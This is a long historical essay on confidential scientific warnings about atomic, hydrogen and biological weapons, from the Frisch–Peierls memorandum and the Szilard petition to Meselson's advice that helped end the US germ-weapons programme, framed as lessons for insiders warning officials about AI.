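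Frisch and Peierls admitted they had no information that anyone else had thought of an atomic bomb, but they warned that Germany might be developing one because the theory was all in print. Since no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, they argued that the best defence was the threat to retaliate with the same weapon. Separating the uranium would take months even if everything went well, so Britain would be too late if it waited for proof that Germany had a bomb. They therefore urged Britain to start building one at once, even if it never intended to use it to attack anyone.

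This reasoning is careful, and most of it would apply equally well in Germany. A German physicist who assumed that Britain might be building a bomb could follow the same steps and conclude that Germany needed its own programme, and the argument includes no condition under which either side should stop.

Frisch and Peierls suggested ways to check their assumption. Intelligence officers could look into recent German purchases of uranium and find out where Klaus Clusius was, since he had invented the best separation method and would probably run any German plant. To limit the harm from an attack, they proposed squads who would enter the danger zone in lead-plated cars or aircraft, measure the radiation and keep other people out. They also worried about what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, and wrote that the report had to stay secret because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking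 along the right lines".

Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to the government's scientific advisers. A committee code-named MAUD began work in April 1940. At first it excluded Frisch, who was officially an enemy alien, and Peierls, who had only just become a British subject. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible, would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and could be ready by the end of 1943. It estimated that a plant would cost around £5 million. Winston Churchill wrote that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives" but approved the project at the end of August.

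The British sent their findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee, which had been set up in response to Einstein's warning. Oliphant discovered this when he flew over in August 1941, and he began lobbying American physicists himself. Briggs seems to have been cautious and secretive rather than intent on blocking the bomb, but in effect he suppressed a much better warning than Einstein's.

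Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead. The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. The project eventually employed nearly 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the first grant.

The MAUD report succeeded where Einstein's letter had failed. The historian David Holloway points out in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the report's timetable fell within the expected length of the war, since nobody thought Germany would be beaten in the next two or three years. The report also gave a weight for the bomb, a method of making it and a date by which it could be ready, whereas Einstein had only raised the possibility of one. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect the firmer claim to make officials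 hurry. But France had fallen since 1939 and the United States was drifting into the war, so the report's content can't fully explain its success.

It is harder to say when somebody else would have made the Birmingham calculation. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, worked out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. Holloway notes that they relied on a paper about critical mass that Peierls had published openly, after wondering whether he should. Because of the war, Zeldovich and Khariton did not publish their result. So physicists elsewhere were perhaps a year from discovering the idea, and those in America might have reached it sooner.

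The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a month before Japan agreed to surrender. If the project had finished even six months later, the Second World War would probably have ended without an atomic bomb. Of the four warnings, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum is the most likely to have changed what happened, because it gave officials information that newspapers were not about to report.

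### How the secret reached Moscow

A public warning in America prompted Soviet scientists to begin warning their own government well before 1942. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by William Laurence, who feared a Nazi bomb and wrote that Germany had ordered its physicists to drop all other work and study uranium. According to Plokhy, the Yale historian George Vernadsky mailed the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent geochemist in the Soviet Union, who by the end of July had helped persuade the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a commission on uranium.

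The commission did not produce a bomb programme. In October 1940 Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, two young physicists in Kharkiv, proposed a uranium bomb to the defence commissariat, whose experts rejected the idea. The following February, Maslov (1941) appealed directly to the head of the armed forces in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*. In the official answer, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, Khlopin (1941) regarded practical atomic energy as a distant prospect. Germany invaded in June, and nearly all Soviet nuclear research stopped.

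Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, tried again in April 1942. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* recounts that he had looked through recent foreign physics journals and found nothing about fission. Western physicists had agreed to withhold such papers so that Germany couldn't use them. Flyorov realised that physicists would not have stopped publishing on such an exciting subject by accident, and he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own programme.

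By then the Soviet secret police had held the MAUD report for about six months. It had reached Moscow from London in October 1941, "almost certainly" through John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, according to a passage from Holloway's book that Peierls quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1995. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that material this good was a trap.

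More intelligence followed, including news of German work on uranium. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of the work. When Kurchatov saw the MAUD report, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

Historians disagree about what Flyorov contributed. Some Russian accounts call his letters decisive, because the official who oversaw wartime science confirmed receiving one. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made any difference by itself. According to *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, Beria had told Stalin about the American and British plans early in 1942, so Flyorov was probably telling Stalin something he already knew. Flyorov may still have helped a little, because a physicist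 reaching the same conclusion through library research made it less likely that the spies' documents were fakes.

The Soviet government rejected the bomb in April 1941, when its own scientists were describing what uranium could do. It started a project in September 1942, in the middle of a desperate war, and the main new information was that other countries were taking the bomb seriously. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's online race reacted in much the same way to an opponent's last move.

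The leaked confidential report also did more to alert Moscow than the newspaper article had. Laurence told every reader that a bomb might be possible, and his article led to a commission of academics. The MAUD report reached only a few people in Moscow, but it was the kind of detailed report for officials that is very valuable to spies, because it contained the calculations and the British government plainly believed them.

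Secrecy did work against Germany, the country Frisch and Peierls were worried about. After the war the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes one of them, Walther Gerlach, on what he had known of enemy uranium research: "Absolutely nothing. All the information we got was absurd."

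### What the spies saved

The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist whom Peierls had hired in 1941. Fuchs later worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He warned Moscow that plutonium tends to split spontaneously, which ruins the simplest bomb design, and in June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the design that worked. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of that design.

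Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut months or even years from the Soviet programme (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). That range is wide, and it can't be narrowed by testing what would have happened without the spies. Since the files opened, Russians have argued bitterly about how much the spies contributed. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway sees national pride behind the dispute, because a large role for spies suggests that Russia could advance only by borrowing from the West.

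Some of the Soviet project's worst delays came from uranium shortages and reactor faults rather than a lack of physics secrets. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton, by then a leading figure in the project, had helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is within Holloway's range for the time saved by all the espionage. Later, faults that no spy could have prevented shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year.

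Stolen information can also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists pursued a design of that kind until early 1954, but Holloway reports that it never worked.

Even with all this intelligence on how to build a bomb, the wartime Soviet project stayed small, and Stalin did not spend heavily on it until he had seen a bomb used. The Wilson Center has published a translated letter in which Kurchatov pleads with Beria for more support. In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for another 400 people. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about a third of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

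### The German bomb that nobody was building

The German project was losing importance while the American one grew. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German army decided to concentrate on weapons it could have within nine months. It handed the uranium work back to civilian research bodies early in 1942. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the scientists and concluded that Germany could not have an atomic bomb before the war ended. Heisenberg had asked for so little money that Speer doubted the scientists were serious.

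Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German project cost about 10 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million, from 1939 to 1945, a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. They count fewer than 100 people working on it. Holloway has seen an estimate of about 1,000 that includes everybody involved, which is still very few. Harteck, who had promised the army an unsurpassable advantage, could not get enough uranium for his own reactor experiment in 1940. A recent calculation suggests he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide, but his colleagues sent him 185 kilograms.

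Popp and de Klerk go further, arguing that the scientists deliberately avoided progress to keep politicians from taking an interest in a bomb. If so, German insiders slowed the race by discouraging officials, the reverse of what Frisch and Peierls did. The evidence is weak, though. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, but only after he had heard about Hiroshima. Hahn said he didn't believe it, and a younger colleague, Erich Bagge, called the idea absurd. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, treats this conversation as the beginning of a legend. The scientists may simply have believed, and told officials, that the job was too big for Germany in wartime.

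Britain and Germany received expert advice about the bomb within a year of each other. Britain decided to pursue it, and Germany did not. Churchill and Speer were both considering whether their country could build the bomb before the war ended, not whether it was dangerous, and the British scientists advised that Britain could.

The Allies learned how little Germany had done only after they had committed themselves to building a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists discovered in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation adds that they seem to have made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies in search of German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg. It found from the papers of Weizsäcker,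 whose presence at the Berlin institute had worried Einstein and Szilard, that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed.

### Einstein's regret

Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life, as quoted in Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He told *Newsweek* in 1947, "Had I known that the Germans would not succeed in developing an atomic bomb ..."

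But Einstein could not have known that. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and its uranium exports really had stopped. The German army had opened its nuclear section seven weeks before he signed the letter. Some years later, people who knew far more than Einstein did still had reason to share his fear. Eugene Wigner, who had helped Szilard with the letter and went on to design American reactors, warned that Germany could complete six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942. In 1954, Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that the German danger had been "some justification" for signing.

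Einstein probably also blamed himself for too much. Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so heavily without credible reports of a German project, or that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort if the Americans had not built the bomb and used it on Japan. If so, a mistaken fear started the nuclear arms race. But Einstein's letter was only a small part of what raised that fear in Washington, and the British would have sent their report whether or not he had signed anything.

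Einstein asked the government to speed up because of what Germany might be doing, but he didn't ask it to check whether the threat was real or suggest what to do if it wasn't. That is a better criticism of his warning than that it turned out to be wrong. Frisch and Peierls at least proposed the intelligence work that could have settled the question. The army had judged Einstein a security risk in 1940 and kept him out of the project, so nobody told him in 1944 that the danger he had reported did not exist, and he could not act on the finding.

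## Confidential objections to the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1944–1950

Some scientists inside the American bomb project came to share Einstein's doubts. Between 1944 and 1950 they argued in confidence for holding a weapon back, or for approaching the Soviet Union before anyone used one. Because they urged restraint, their reports are closer to an AI insider's warning than the letters that began the programmes.

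### Bohr's audiences with Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the atomic bomb project had advanced. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break up after the war and an arms race to follow. In lectures published by The New York Review of Books, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, said Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to speak privately to Stalin before the bomb was ready and offer cooperation in exchange for a world in which no country could prepare weapons in secret. Bohr thought the same offer would look like a threat if the Allies waited. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his July 1944 memorandum, in which he wrote that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

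Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, which few insiders could hope to do. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt responded with a word of encouragement. Churchill saw Bohr in May but bickered with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. According to the Hillsdale College Churchill Project, Churchill allegedly told Bohr that the bomb "involves no difference in the principles of war". Roosevelt saw Bohr in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

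A few weeks later, on 18 or 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, named after the British code word for the project, gives the text. They rejected the suggestion that the world be told about the bomb with a view to international control, and agreed that they might use it against Japan. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson, the war secretary, had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. The State Department later printed the memorandum with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, but replaced the order about Bohr with a row of dots.

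Bohr had never suggested telling the world before talking to Stalin. Even people who trusted him misunderstood his plan. Vannevar Bush, who favoured international control, vouched for Bohr to Roosevelt on 22 September, but *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) described Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb. This was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bohr was partly to blame, since he wrote in long, unclear sentences, and Oppenheimer admitted it was easy "for even wise men not to know what Bohr was talking about".

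Bohr's use of a go-between also made it look as if he was leaking secrets. Roosevelt wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet. But by Oppenheimer's account, the suspicion ended Bohr's communication with the president, and Bohr never got to see Stimson.

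Klaus Fuchs, who actually was spying for Moscow, was already at Los Alamos. In November 1945 the Soviet secret police sent a physicist to question Bohr in Copenhagen. In *What Bohr told Beria*, Wellerstein (2012) finds that Bohr revealed almost nothing the US government hadn't already published, and spoke most freely about international control.

Even when properly understood, Bohr's plan was open to reasonable objections. Stalin might have responded to the news by speeding up his own bomb project. But he had known about the American project since 1942, so Roosevelt would have revealed much less than he feared. A stronger objection is that Stalin probably would not have let inspectors into Soviet factories. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for inspection in 1946, but by then the United States had used the bomb, which is the situation Bohr had wanted to avoid.

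A weaker version of his advice did reach the next president. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson and Truman on atomic policy, agreed that Truman should use the Potsdam conference in July to talk with Stalin about the future of atomic energy. But after seeing the Red Army at first hand, Stimson grew wary. In a paper printed by the State Department, he advised Truman to go slowly with any disclosure until Russia put its own proposed constitution into effect. Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that he had a powerful new weapon, but didn't mention control of atomic energy.

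Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. CERN Courier notes that few workers at the laboratory questioned whether they should continue. Rotblat might have prompted more of them to ask, but he did not publish his reasons until 1985.

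### The Franck Report

In June 1945, after Germany's defeat, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote to Stimson about Japan. James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, the main author of Einstein's letter. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts, or by buying up uranium, because the Soviet Union surely had some. A bigger stockpile wouldn't make the country safe either, since an enemy with fewer bombs could still strike first and destroy its crowded cities. The remaining option was international control, but other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning. So Franck and colleagues proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the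 United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck and colleagues also wrote that if agreement was hopeless, the United States should put off even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race late and "on the basis of guesswork". This anticipates Bostrom's point about demonstrations, but it is also advice on how to win a race. They said outright that the delay would lengthen the American lead, if Congress and the public kept paying for the work.

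The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, though Groves had expected it to take about twenty years.

Franck took the report to Washington and left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, added a note pointing out that the report neglected the lives the bomb might save. Within days, four scientists who advised the Interim Committee (Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) reported that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four who answered this objection understood the bomb at least as well as Franck did, but they were less well placed to judge whether Japan would surrender without it. Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

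The Franck Report stayed secret for less than a year. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, recounts how Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, asked for its release in January 1946. Army censors cut several purely political passages, and the rest appeared that May. They inked out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein needed the original to read it. The sentence seems to express the fear that a surprise attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

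### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard had already tried to go around the army. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it to Truman. The first version of his July petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked for a complete ban on using atomic bombs in the war and drew 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It warned that a country which set the precedent of using it might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

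Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the final version of his petition. At least 67 more signed a separate text at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, which asked for a demonstration. Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, later went through the government's file. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 names on three petitions, though he found slightly fewer than 70 from Chicago. More people might have signed. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that the military stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

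Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and it moved slowly:

- On 19 July he gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols.
- On 25 July Nichols sent it to Groves and recommended forwarding it to the president with suitable comments, partly as a way of keeping scientists inside "proper channels". The order to bomb Japan went out the same day.
- On 1 August Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's, where an assistant put it in the secret file. Truman never saw it.

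In 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, recorded why officials had stopped the petition from going further. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to speak through their four representatives, and that the president was abroad. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the representatives had told the committee that opinions differed but had also opposed the signers' position.

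Truman did hear some of the argument from other people. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, opposed using the bomb without warning and told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. He might also have thought he had met Szilard's main condition, because the Allies published surrender terms on 26 July and Japan rejected them. Those terms, however, mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future. So the petition would probably not have changed his mind, and Szilard didn't expect it to.

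Nichols cited a poll to support his claim that most scientists backed the army. Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its staff thought. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that eight section chiefs showed five options to some of their staff, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. The laboratory's Argonne site and patent division did not take part. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, or 150 people.

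| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

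Nichols added the first two rows and reported 61% in favour of military use. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and reported 72% in favour of a demonstration first. Both sums are correct. Both include the option that almost half the voters chose, a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base full of people. Nobody asked the voters which they meant. But only 15% chose the option that left everything to the military, so Nichols should have been more cautious about his conclusion.

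After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves had it classified again, and one of his officers explained in a secret letter that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Gest dates the petition's release to September 1958, though a stamp on *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* suggests that some of the papers were not released until 1961. Groves had also written to Cherwell for evidence to use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), but he found nothing usable. Most of the signers did not work on weapons after the war, some because they could not get clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

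In his short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Szilard offers the petition in his own defence. The prosecutor has it struck out on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

### What the scientists won in public

After Hiroshima, the scientists could argue in public. In June 1945 Franck could not have published his report without revealing the bomb to Japan and every other government. By the autumn everyone knew the bomb existed, and the US government had published a long technical history of the project, so a public warning revealed very little.

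Their first target was the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which the War Department had drafted. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first. Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington, formed a federation, lobbied senators and gave talks. Rabinowitch wanted the Franck Report released as part of this campaign, to show that scientists had thought about the politics of the bomb before it was dropped. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 January 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army.

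This was a limited victory. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was working on the bill, and the final law imposed strict secrecy rules, with a possible death penalty for the worst breaches. It also gave the military a liaison committee. The civilians kept making bombs, and the American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to roughly 170 in 1949.

The scientists wanted international control even more, and they didn't get it. Oppenheimer helped write an American plan for it in 1946, but negotiations at the United Nations failed. Publicity could move Congress, which answered to voters, but not Stalin. It also didn't protect everyone who spoke. Time reported that in Britain, Churchill wanted the law used "with utmost vigor" against scientists who threatened to publish what they knew.

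### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 law also gave the new commission a General Advisory Committee of outside experts. The scientists' public campaign had thus helped create a much better confidential channel than the one Szilard used, and in 1949 the committee's members used it to oppose the hydrogen bomb.

The Soviet test of August 1949 revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, or "super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen, and could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. The commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme to build it. At the end of October all eight members present, including the chairman, Oppenheimer, advised against it. They also recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, so their objection was not a pacifist one.

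They gave their reasons in two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, said that the United States should never build the weapon. They argued that any military use of it would kill huge numbers of civilians, and that it might become a "weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. In terms of RAND's model of a two-country race, they were saying that coming first was worth little more than coming second. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

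Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they attached the condition that the United States should invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought inspectors wouldn't be essential, because a hydrogen bomb needs testing and other countries could probably detect a test. An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic test within days.

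The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He wrote that he disliked the idea of the super but could not conclude that the United States should do without it. Seaborg had signed the Franck Report, and in 1945 he and Oppenheimer had each taken roughly the opposite side from the one they now took on the super.

The committee also estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who wanted the bomb, used those odds as his first premise when he wrote to Truman in November. His other premises were that the Soviet Union could probably build one too, and that moral arguments would not stop it from doing so. Officials who wanted to go ahead could thus use the objectors' technical judgement and ignore their objections.

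The commission itself split three to two against a crash programme. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon alone, and McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, pressed hard to build it. Senator Edwin Johnson also broke the secrecy by mentioning the super on television on 1 November, and the publicity made it harder for Truman to say no.

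Truman gave the question to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission. Acheson took the committee's case seriously, but Arneson, by then his adviser on atomic energy, later said that Acheson couldn't see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The three met Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that he set out his doubts, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, the others said yes, and the meeting ended after seven minutes. Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Two days later the British arrested Fuchs, who had known the early American ideas for the weapon, and in March Truman approved a much larger effort.

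Officials heard this objection. The government's own advisers raised it, and commissioners, generals and cabinet members argued over it for three months. Later evidence supports part of Truman's reasoning. Soviet physicists had been working seriously on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness.

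That is a strong reply to the six members who wanted to renounce the weapon whatever anyone else did, but a weaker one to Fermi and Rabi, who wanted to ask Moscow for a pledge first. The physicist Herbert York, who later ran an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited with little risk, because its atomic stockpile was so large and it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. York wrote knowing how slowly the Soviet work had gone. Still, if he is right, Truman, who never asked Moscow for a pledge, could have done so with very little risk.

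The advice, which Truman rejected, stayed secret until the 1970s. Churchill, who had dismissed Bohr in 1944, later came to a view similar to Bohr's. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, he grasped the scale of the hydrogen bomb only in February 1954, when he read a report of a speech by an American congressman, and he spent his last months in office urging the Soviet and American leaders to meet. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the removal of Oppenheimer's security clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him.

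## Advice that helped end the US biological weapons programme, 1963–1972

Nearly twenty years after Truman overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the army had already stockpiled. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had first seen the programme as a government consultant, made part of the case for this in private papers that reached the White House. It is one of the best examples for people who advise insiders to tell officials and not the public.

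### The trouble with a cheap weapon

Meselson spent the summer of 1963 at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, so his boss let him look into chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls a tour of Fort Detrick, the army's germ-weapons laboratory in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

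Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best possible reason to stop developing them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asks in the interview. Nuclear weapons cost so much that few countries could have them, which suited the United States. A cheap weapon that could kill a city would add little to American power but much to that of other countries.

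Meselson gave the military reasoning to a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April 1969, in testimony later printed as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. People infected with anthrax take days to fall ill, and their government could fire every missile it had before then, because germs don't damage missiles. Nobody could be sure that an anthrax bomb would work either, because human lungs respond to bacteria far less predictably than human bodies respond to blast and heat. He concluded that a germ attack on a nuclear power would be "absolutely lunatic".

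Poor countries might acquire biological weapons even though they are unreliable. A country with no nuclear weapons has nothing better to threaten with, and a threat that might work can still deter. When Senator Clifford Case suggested this, Meselson agreed.

Meselson (1969) wrote *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He argued that the United States would lose nothing by giving up the option of using lethal germs first, because it could already destroy populations with nuclear weapons. Many countries without nuclear weapons could develop germ weapons, though apparently none had yet, and American testing and factory-building had made other countries uncertain of American intentions. "Our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them," he wrote. He recommended only a binding promise not to use the weapons first,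 but Nixon went further.

### From the safe to the Situation Room

For almost six years the argument made no progress. The agency's director asked the White House to take up the subject, but McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy. West Germany later asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored on its soil. That request brought chemical weapons to cabinet level and led some people to read Meselson's papers, but the germ programme continued.

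Scientists also tried public pressure. In 1967 about 5,000 of them signed a petition asking President Johnson to review the policy and promise not to use such weapons first. Meselson helped to organise the petition, and it reached Johnson's staff. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints a memorandum from the White House science office about a scientists' petition. Johnson did not end the programme.

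Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger and Meselson had been friends for years. They had eaten lunch in the same Harvard building and used to talk in Kissinger's office while both were going through divorces. Meselson says they met by chance at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" Meselson offered to write him some papers.

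Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, made the formal request for a review. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reproduces the declassified memorandum he sent to Kissinger on 30 April 1969, in which he asked for an immediate study because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. Meselson testified in closed session the same day, so his testimony can hardly have prompted the request. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May.

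Meselson also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, and Kissinger later told him that it had got Nixon interested in biological weapons. A list of letters in the Meselson Archive's *1969* shows Kissinger thanking him for the book on 23 June, nearly four weeks after the study began. The novel probably didn't prompt the study, though it may have kept the president interested.

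In a summary for Kissinger, the National Security Council staff wrote that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. On 29 August Meselson told Michael Guhin, who was handling the subject on Kissinger's staff, that his paper needed another two or three weeks. The Pentagon was late too, which helped Meselson. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October.

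By then other insiders were recommending more than Meselson's paper had. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, reminded Kissinger that a panel of government science advisers had proposed renouncing all offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Officials from the main departments met at the White House on 30 October. On 17 November a State Department official advised the secretary of state to back Laird, who wanted to limit biological research to defence and guarding against technological surprise.

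Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, citing the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. Kissinger sent the secret order the same day. That order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and backed the principles of Britain's draft treaty. It limited research to defence, but allowed work on "offensive aspects" needed to decide what defences the country required.

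The order left toxins unsettled. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can also make some of them. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep all toxins, the State Department wanted none, and Kissinger proposed banning only those made from living organisms. After Meselson sent Kissinger another paper, Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered. That section quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". This is the clearest sign of Meselson's personal influence, although his most effective point came from a newspaper and the evidence rests on his own memory of what Kissinger told him.

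### Why germs went and nerve gas stayed

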